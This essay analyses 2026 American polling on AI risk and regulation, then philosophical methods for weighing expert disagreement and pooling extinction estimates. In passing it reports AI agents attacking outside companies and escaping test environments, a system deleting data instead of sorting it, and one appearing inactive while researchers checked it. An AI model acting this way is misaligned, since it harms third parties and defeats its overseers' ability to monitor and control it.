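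The share was almost as high before the attacks by OpenAI's agents in July, so the attacks do not explain this result. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 59% from a Fox News poll in January, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February. In the Pew poll, 16% answered "not sure" and only 19% thought the pace was about right. The Pew and AP-NORC polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but some of the people who told AP-NORC that the pace is about right may have no opinion.

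Demand for regulation is about as common. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers two rounds of the same survey. In February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in June and July 68% did, a rise small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a higher figure for March, 74%. But Quinnipiac asked only whether the government was doing enough, whereas Annenberg also offered "about the right amount", which a quarter of its respondents chose in the first round.

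Republicans also want more AI regulation, though less often than Democrats. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, including 61% of Republicans, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a polling project that advises Democrats and progressive groups, so it has an interest in showing that regulation is popular, but its figures are close to Annenberg's. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

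| Poll | Who answered | What they judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI's advance | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adults | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Whether the government does enough to regulate the use of AI | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
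| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| Labow, for AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The speed of AI's development in the US | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

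Opinion of AI has worsened faster than demand for regulation has grown. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share who thought the government was doing too little rose only from 69% to 74%. Annenberg recorded the steepest change, with opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rising from 49% to 61% in four months.

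Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that they worsened most among young adults. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who tell Gallup that AI does more harm than good has risen from 27% in 2024 to 47% now, according to The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*.

### Jobs and hackers before extinction

In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI's growth, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. AI breaking into secure computer systems ranked first, with 73% calling it a high risk. Next were the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater inequality (54%). Human extinction ranked last at 33% (40% of Democrats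 and 24% of Republicans).

One in three Americans is a large share to see a high risk of extinction, but the figure does not show how likely they think extinction is. One respondent may call a 10% chance a high risk because the loss would be total, while another may use the phrase only for something more likely than not. We therefore cannot compare the 33% with the percentages that AI researchers give. The figure is also weak evidence of whether people fear losing control of AI in the way that Hinton or Bengio does. The closest other survey item, about people being unable to make decisions without AI, concerns dependence on a machine that does what its users ask.

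Other polls show a similar order of concerns. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports on an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 56% thought it hurts job creation. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers.

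People mostly fear for other people's jobs, not their own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Critics who attribute the demand for regulation to workers protecting their own jobs have to explain that gap.

In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But "human control" can mean much less than preventing a superhuman system from taking over. Many of the adults who want human control may want a person to check the machine's work and have no view about superhuman AI. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool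 had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human involved as well as the AI.

The public is hopeful about AI in fewer areas than it is worried. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, far more than for any of the twelve other areas covered in the survey's two rounds. Amodei's story about his father's illness would make sense to these people. A rule that visibly delayed treatments might lose their support, even if they favored tighter regulation in general.

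### Slow down, but stay ahead of China

The CBS News survey found that most Americans want AI development slowed and very few want it stopped. Most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Taken literally, these views conflict unless China slows down too or the United States has a large enough lead to give up some of it. Respondents did not have to resolve this conflict because the survey covered the two subjects separately.

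When poll questions force people to choose, their answers depend heavily on what they would have to give up. Fox News asked whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first, and the public interest won by 80% to 19%. Two years earlier, ITIF (2024), a technology think tank in Washington, asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if that let countries like China take the lead. Staying at the frontier won by 43% to 35%. Some of the difference may reflect a change of opinion between 2024 and 2026, but only ITIF's question mentioned a rival who would benefit from American restraint.

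AP-NORC asked people to rate each priority separately, so they could have called all of them very important. About half gave that rating to technological innovation, and slightly fewer than half gave it to competition with China. That is weak support for competition, the goal President Trump mentions most often. However, Republicans rated competition higher than Democrats did, and the question did not describe what losing the race might mean.

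The answers to Annenberg's question about China show how unfamiliar this subject is. Only 5% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China" over ten years, while 43% expected a negative one and 30% were not sure. Given the question's wording, the 43% may think America is losing or may dislike the race itself, so the result doesn't support either side.

An agreement with other countries would let the United States slow down without falling behind. In the Fox News poll, 51% thought the country should coordinate with others on AI regulation and 49% preferred it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. So the proposal most likely to reconcile the public's two wishes is more partisan than either of them. All of these polls are American, and people in countries with no hope of leading in AI may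 see much less conflict between these wishes.

### Who should regulate

Many people who want more regulation doubt that the government can provide it. In February, Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Confidence was already low in 2023, when 39% in a Fox News poll were confident in federal regulation, compared with 36% in 2026. That three-point fall may be chance, though RealClearPolling describes it as growing distrust.

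People can want more regulation from a government they distrust without contradicting themselves. They may think that even a clumsy regulator would be better than the companies' own promises. Still, opponents of early rules can point to the same figures, since much of the public finds believable their claim that legislators will write bad law.

Neither party has gained much from the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Democrats are free to write an AI law, but these results give them little reason to think voters already prefer their version.

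The public's ideas about who should be responsible are even vaguer. In the Fox News poll, 54% of voters gave "a great deal" of responsibility to the tech industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third had no answer. Congress is fighting over this question in the dispute about preempting state laws, and the public gives it little guidance.

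Navigator Research reports that Americans most trust independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Mandatory audits by outside experts would fit this preference better than a voluntary agreement or a licensing office run by a political appointee. But a law would have to specify who chooses the experts and who pays them, and either decision could compromise the independence that makes people trust them.

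### Polls from campaigning organisations

Independent pollsters rarely ask about superhuman AI by name. Most of the detailed figures come from organisations that advocate a position, so the wording of their questions is worth checking, though the figures may still be accurate.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the results. 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI before confirming that it is safe and controllable, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Another 16% favoured developing it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

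Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. But they also read that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, so someone who had never considered the subject would start from a rather alarming forecast.

Some respondents seem to have been confused. Two-thirds called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23% called it a bad reason. Hardly anyone thinks extinction doesn't matter, so some of the 23% probably missed the negative in the question. Respondents could support as many approaches to regulation as they liked. Regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software each drew more support than an immediate pause, which just under two-thirds backed. At least a quarter of the sample must therefore have supported regulating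 AI both like medicines and like software, although governments check new drugs for years and hardly check most new software at all.

Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI worry more, but its test of knowledge partly measures agreement with the case for danger. Among those who scored high on the test, which covered what AI can already do, 79% saw extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48% of low scorers. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who gave that answer had accepted part of the case for danger before they reached the later questions. Those who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development, with 46% supporting it.

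The AI Policy Institute, which promotes safety rules, polled 1,007 likely voters who had volunteered for online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents mostly chose between two policies, and the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims that each option faced its strongest objection. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. They preferred required government review before release over voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

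The claim about strongest objections is too generous. In its introduction, the institute states the sceptics' case well, which is that early rules could forfeit medical advances and cede ground to China. But it describes the "no regulation" option as one that made users responsible for any illegal activity, so voters who rejected that option did not necessarily reject the argument about China. The 86% agreement that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch doesn't show much either, because the statement mentioned no drawback to having one.

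The two surveys also show how much the form of a question matters. In June, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% chose the nearest position, which included opposition to ever building it. The samples and dates differ, but people often agree with a reasonable-sounding statement that they would not choose from a list.

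The institute found that concern about AI rises with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. But in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. Annenberg also found younger people more negative. Young voters may differ from young adults in general, and being concerned about AI is not the same as thinking it bad for society. Still, a reversal this large is a reason not to rely on the institute's breakdowns by age.

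On the broad question of regulation, the campaigners' polls and independent polls broadly agree. About two-thirds to three-quarters of respondents in the independent polls want more regulation, and 59% to 78% chose or supported oversight in the AI Policy Institute's questions. For specific measures, such as review before release or conditions on superhuman AI, there is less independent polling to check the campaigners' numbers against.

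### Does public support amount to a mandate?

The November elections are poor evidence of a mandate on AI, although Democrats plan to act on it. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result to economic frustration and describes the vote as a referendum on Trump. Large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but people can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills rather than AI. In October, Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted Congress and the president to prioritise AI, though inflation and the economy ranked higher.

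Fairness and legitimacy are better reasons to listen to the public than elections are. Isabelle Freiling, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, says in KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* that the public needs a say because AI harms some groups more than others, and that broad debate would give regulation legitimacy. She compares leaving the rules to AI companies with letting Exxon decide how to regulate oil.

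Her argument is strongest if one separates questions of fact from questions of values. A random sample of adults cannot add to what researchers know about how likely a superhuman system is to escape control. But how much risk of disaster to accept in return for cures and economic growth depends on values, and a doctorate in machine learning gives nobody special authority over that choice. Everyone would bear the harm, yet almost nobody outside the companies has had a say in the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions seems to apply equally to a company that exposes people to a danger they did not choose.

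Opponents reply that opinions on an unfamiliar subject are too shallow to support this argument. More than half of Quinnipiac's respondents said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. Answers also depend on wording, as the questions about China show. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), which let people answer in their own words, found that replies about AI in war differed according to whether the question was abstract or specific. It introduced its question on jobs by quoting an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The replies mostly expressed fear, which the warning probably encouraged.

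Some swings in the numbers, however, can reflect consistent preferences rather than shallow opinions. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres without any AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. Someone who likes regulated data centres best, a ban second and unregulated data centres least would support the ban in the first case and oppose it in the second. The same ranking explains why a temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost badly to mandatory standards. Anyone who quotes the 63% as support for a ban should mention that the alternative was no regulation.

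Annenberg provides a more direct test, because it interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds. If they had answered at random, their two sets of answers would hardly match. The correlation between a person's earlier and later view of AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was 0.66, so their views of AI were about as steady as their reports of their own behaviour. The first figure leaves out about 150 of the people interviewed twice, presumably those who answered "not sure", which makes opinion look somewhat firmer than it is. Annenberg did not publish the same measure for its question on regulation.

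Opinion may still change as people become familiar with AI. In 2024 Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, commenting on ITIF's survey, expected more people to use AI, benefit from it and realise that their worst fears had not come true. Use has since grown. In less than a year, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, but the share who expected harm also rose. Heavy users do think better of AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of them expected it to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet 63% of heavy users also said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users.

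The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about public issues, argues in The Contrarian that people tend to imagine AI as either inevitable progress or inevitable apocalypse, and that politicians who call it unstoppable undermine the demand for rules. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives some reason to doubt the second claim. Two-thirds of its respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and nearly three-quarters of the whole sample still supported slow, heavily regulated development. People can evidently expect the technology and still want to control it, though they might have been keener to do so if they had thought it avoidable.

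A deliberative panel would be a better test of what people want once they understand the choice. Its organisers would pick citizens at random, let them question experts from both sides for several days and only then ask for their views. They could also tell participants about the drawbacks of each rule, including delayed medicines and a smaller lead over China, which pollsters mostly leave out. Without such evidence, legislators can reasonably take the polls as support for compulsory safety standards, which were more popular than either no regulation or a ban. They cannot claim that most Americans want superhuman AI permanently banned, because only 30% did even in the survey paid for by the Future of Life Institute.

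## What should a government believe when experts disagree?

If one researcher tells a legislator that the chance of existential catastrophe is 20% and another says it is 0.1%, the legislator usually cannot check either figure. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem for about twenty years, in which two equally competent people examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Their answers don't apply directly to a government, because it is not a party to the dispute, but they help show how much a government can learn by counting opinions and when it has to look at the reasons behind them.

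### Equal weight or better reasons

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, the philosopher Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who always split restaurant bills in their heads. When their answers differ, each is right about half the time. One evening, one gets $43 a share and the other gets $45, and neither is more tired or has drunk more. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as roughly equally likely. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On the equal-weight view, a peer's judgment deserves as much weight as one's own.

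Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view with a case about horse racing. Two friends judge a long series of close finishes by eye and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident in his own verdict whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements he could conclude that he had been right about 70 times and was the better judge. His only evidence would be that his friend saw the races differently. Elga considers that inference absurd and concludes that the right level of confidence was 50% each time.

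Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that on the equal-weight view the original evidence stops mattering. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They meet and split the difference at 80%. On this view, 80% is now the reasonable thing for them to believe, though neither has given the other a good reason for it. This could happen in any group whose members mostly talk to like-minded people, whether they work on AI safety or write against it.

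Kelly thinks that the reasons for a view and other people's opinions of it both count as evidence. A mathematician who has proved a conjecture should become less sure of it if all her colleagues reject the proof, even if it is sound, because she may have made a mistake she cannot see. But a sound proof is still very strong evidence, so one colleague's doubts should not lower her confidence to 50%.

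Kelly allows that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people assign probabilities of 20% and 80% to a claim, and has no access to their evidence, can reasonably settle on 50%. A legislator who has read only survey results is in nearly the same position, but she can learn the experts' reasons by reading their published arguments and calling them as witnesses.

Elga also explains why people in real disputes rarely treat their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about related questions such as souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion, and the equal-weight view does not require her to compromise. Similarly, people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI often disagree about how fast AI will improve and how hard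 it would be to control. This may help explain why months of debate in the Persuasion Tournament changed so few minds.

In the later article *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen doubts that Ann can dismiss Beth so easily. If Ann considers Beth honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, and thinks these qualities lead people to correct answers, she has some reason to take Beth seriously that does not depend on their views about abortion. The principle behind this, which he calls Independence, is that we should judge another person's credentials without relying on our own reasoning about the disputed question. The rule is useful for officials, who learn nothing from either expert if they trust Hinton because they already think he is right about extinction and ignore LeCun because they already think he is wrong about it.

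Philosophers have not settled how to respond to disagreement. *More hope for conciliationism*, which defends the family of views that includes equal weight, acknowledges that this family has received largely negative attention. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal-weight view requires its own believers to become less confident in it, because not everyone believes it. A government therefore cannot claim that philosophy requires it to average its experts. Still, Elga, Christensen and Kelly all accept that disagreement from a well-qualified person is normally a reason to be less sure.

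### Choosing between experts without being one

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

Laypeople often cannot tell whether a technical premise is true, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert has more expertise, though he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show skill in debate. Congress could reduce that problem by asking each side to answer the other's main objections in writing, where fluent speakers have less of an advantage.

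Counting the experts on each side can mislead, because some may only be repeating others. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Suppose an official thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. Then an expert warns that it is real. If the expert is twice as likely to give this warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently gives the same warning, the odds double again, to about 31%. But if the second expert would have repeated the first one's warning whether or not the danger was real, the probability stays at 18%, however many such experts there are.

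Goldman accepts that an expert can add some weight without being completely independent, provided she hears a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and would have reported any she found. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers should count for something at least when they chose carefully whom to follow, because their choice is then evidence that the leader is reliable. Even so, the 1,489 people who answered AI Impacts' question in December 2024 represent far fewer than 1,489 independent opinions, because many of them had read the same papers and heard the same famous colleagues. Sceptics who cite one another are not fully independent either.

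Credentials do not help much here, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the same prize. Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports funded by drug companies. An outsider can use such information when only one expert has something to gain. But an outsider may never notice a bias that a whole field shares, and the people best placed to point it out work in that field.

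Goldman suspects that track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see who was right. People can never check forecasts of extinction this way, but they can check forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction estimates as a basis for policy, think the checkable forecasts are worth making.

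Forecasts need careful definitions, though. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, because the question defines parity as doing well on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. They don't think exam results can even show whether AI will replace workers. An official could still ask which experts already expected AI agents to break out of their test environments before OpenAI's did. Those experts deserve more trust about what agents will do next, and perhaps a little more about extinction.

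### Combining 20% and 0.1%

Suppose an official still trusts two camps equally, and the worried camp puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Combining such figures into one probability is called pooling, and the result depends heavily on the method.

The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.1% is about 10%. For the geometric mean of the odds, a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a 0.1% chance becomes odds of 1 to 999, or about 0.001. The square root of their product is about 0.016, which converts back to a probability of about 1.6%. An official who gives the sceptics a nine-in-ten chance of being right, and the worried camp one in ten, adds nine-tenths of 0.1% to a tenth of 20% and gets about 2%.

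| Method | If the sceptics say 0.1% | If the sceptics say one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.05% | 10.00% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| One chance in ten that the worried camp is right | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The arithmetic mean suits cases where one camp is roughly right about the world and the official doesn't know which. A driver might know that a bridge has one of two equally likely designs, one with a 20% chance of collapsing under her and the other with a 0.1% chance. Her risk is about 10%. The AI dispute resembles this if the camps differ over a single fact, such as whether training can reliably give a superhuman system the goals its makers intended.

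The geometric mean fits better when both camps are judging the strength of the same evidence and have erred in opposite directions. People who misjudge rare events tend to be wrong by a multiple, such as ten times too high, so it makes sense to measure the midpoint in multiples too. In odds, the pooled figure is about 16 times lower than the worried camp's and 16 times higher than the sceptics'.

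New evidence also affects the two methods differently. If both camps accept a fact that doubles their odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean rises from 1.6% to 3.1%, whether the official pools the estimates before or after the camps revise them. The arithmetic mean comes to 16.8% if the camps revise their estimates first, and 18.3% if the official pools first and then doubles the odds. These differ because the fact also makes the worried camp more credible, which an even average of the revised estimates does not reflect. An official who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore adjust the weight given to each camp as evidence comes in.

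A determined expert could exploit a weakness in each method. A single answer of zero brings the geometric mean to zero, although nobody could know that a catastrophe is impossible. Exaggerating the risk has more effect on the arithmetic mean. If the worried camp said 90%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 45% and the geometric mean only to 9%.

The one-in-ten calculation is the hardest for sceptics to answer, because it already assumes they are probably right. The official's 2% is still about twenty times their figure. To get below 1%, she would have to give the worried camp less than about one chance in 22 of being right. But anybody who predicts disaster loudly enough could be given weight using the same arithmetic, so it is only as good as the reasons for taking the worried camp seriously. If the official has no such reasons, she can give the camp one chance in ten thousand of being right,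 and its 20% will barely change her estimate.

Among larger groups, a wide spread of opinion pulls the arithmetic mean above the median. If five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13%. If the most worried expert moves to 90%, the mean rises to 21% and the median doesn't change. An estimate can be at most five points below that median, but up to 95 points above it. AI Impacts' December 2024 round showed the same pattern, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more relevant to an official who wants to know how much harm to expect and thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right.

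Averaging experts' estimates also goes wrong when the experts check one another's work independently. In Christensen's example, a doctor is 97% confident about a dose and asks an equally good colleague, who works it out separately and is 96% confident. Averaging the two figures would make the first doctor slightly less confident, when she should be more confident.

The opposite problem is counting an opinion twice. News reports usually attribute an estimate of 10 to 20% to Hinton. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI companies to stop racing towards superhuman AI, write in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. If the lower figure already allows for the views of colleagues who disagree with him, an official who averages it with their estimates gives those views too much weight.

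### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject every figure in the table above. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that combining guesses does not improve them if the forecasters share the same biases. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment. They find that none of these works for extinction from AI.

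Some events resemble past cases more closely than others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by a fifth or so depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison. In 2015, someone estimating whether Greece would leave the euro could have learned something from failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency changes. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superhuman AI or keep control of it. Theories provide no better basis for an estimate. Some researchers estimate how much computing human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs as much as the brain, but the brain's own figure is uncertain, and the method doesn't address whether people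 could control such a system.

That leaves forecasters to rely on judgment. Participants in the Persuasion Tournament had to write down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found to be speculation anyone might offer. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

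A good record on other questions also can't show whose speculation to trust. In their thought experiment, the forecaster who never goes below 1% is hard to tell from the perfect one because they differ only on events with a true probability under 1%, which make up a hundredth of the total. On those events, the imperfect forecaster loses only about 0.01 points on average under the logarithmic scoring rule, so the gap over all events is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 points per forecast. Luck has a much larger effect. The variance of the scores is about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts typically strays from its expected value by √(0.1/N). N has to be around a hundred million for this to fall well below 0.0001. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, the gap is about a hundred times smaller, so N has to be around ten thousand times larger.

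Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules encourage high estimates of rare dangers. A forecaster who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible does best by reporting the mean, about 0.4%, which is well above the middle value. But if the three values really are equally plausible, the mean is the correct probability for her to use, so reporting it isn't a bias.

Their last objection, about legitimacy, is that a state owes people reasons they could accept before it restricts them, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They see no need to look as hard for reasons why estimates might be too low as for reasons they might be too high, until somebody uses low estimates to take away people's freedom. They also fear how officials will use the estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because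 she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a figure they consider about a thousand times too high for that label. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate could seem to justify stopping AI development. They compare the extreme version of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He asks readers to imagine government scientists who report that a new technology could do enormous harm but cannot say exactly how likely that is. He thinks only a radical libertarian would make their agency wait for a precise figure. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with rough estimates, though he concedes that the risks of AI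 are more uncertain than any of these. He adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of legitimacy, if taken seriously, would invalidate much of existing law.

Tokson also argues that history offers some guide, because each part of the scenario has precedents. AI already beats people in narrow fields such as chess and Go. AI systems have also done things their makers did not want. Engineers trained one system to sort data quickly, and it deleted the data instead. Another learned to look inactive when researchers were checking on it. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each part and multiplying the probabilities.

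Multiplying the estimates does not produce a reliable number, because each one has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and small disagreements about each step become large ones in the product. If informed people could put each of three steps anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson's precedents are still useful, because they let people argue about one step at a time and look for evidence on it. There is more evidence for the second step now than when he wrote, since OpenAI's agents have attacked outside companies. The third is still an imperfect analogy, because no extinct species designed and trained the competitor that replaced it.

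Tokson's premise about expert opinion is shakier. He relies on a survey in which most AI experts gave extinction or something equivalent at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, that was true for only one of the four wordings of the question, and only among the people who replied. His case does not need a majority, though, because the agency in his story would still have to respond if a quarter of the relevant scientists saw a serious danger.

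Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should write a law that depends on the risk being 10% rather than 1%. Tokson is right that the lack of a reliable estimate does not show that governments should leave AI alone. The strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about legitimacy depends on the rule, since they say themselves that justification matters more when a policy imposes heavy burdens and some people bear much more of them than others. Their objection is strong against a ban on open models, their own example, but much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which officials can justify without estimating the risk of extinction. Tokson accepts that a regulation can still fail because its costs exceed its benefits.

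Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised two further objections in the comments. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they promise to argue for this later. One reader replied that people who think nobody can estimate the risk are poorly placed to say which policies would raise it. The same reader accepted the essay's advice to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked that these policies also do good if the risk is high.

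The other reader pointed out that neither side's probability of doom shows what difference a law would make. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that people do nothing about it. AI has no such baseline, since people build it, and companies work on making it controllable because customers want products that do as they're told. A legislator needs to know how much a law would reduce the risk, because a law that halves a 2% risk prevents more expected harm than one that reduces a 10% risk to 9.5%.

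### Is disagreement itself a warning?

Both sides treat the disagreement as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people who spent months exchanging arguments still gave estimates that differed by a factor of a hundred or more, and take this as a sign that everyone is speculating. Yudkowsky and Soares take the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. They believe that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, whereas the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for modern AI disagree about superhuman AI.

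Both readings imply that nobody understands the subject well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. When physicists were still arguing about what matter is made of, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because building one requires a detailed understanding of how it works. They think AI is different because companies grow their systems by training them, without understanding what goes on inside. They compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about the basics of their field.

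The comparison depends on the claim that companies can keep making AI more capable without understanding it much better. Expert disagreement cannot support that claim, and the progress of recent years is better evidence for it than any survey. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement does not prove their thesis and tell readers to weigh the arguments. They are less fair when they describe the other side as dismissing concerns with little counterargument, since Khlaaf, Xing, and Narayanan and Kapoor have all given detailed reasons.

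Christensen describes a similar worry about his own profession. Reliable methods tend to lead people to the same answer, so when experts disagree about a question for a long time, their methods are probably unreliable on that question. Members of such a field should not be confident about its controversies unless they have some reason to think they are special. Applied to AI, this counts equally against being sure of catastrophe and being sure of safety.

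Expert disagreement about superhuman AI should make officials more suspicious of precise estimates, but it should leave the odds of catastrophe about where they were. Evidence raises the odds of a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Experts would probably disagree beforehand whether superhuman AI was going to be disastrous or harmless, because none of them has seen such a system.

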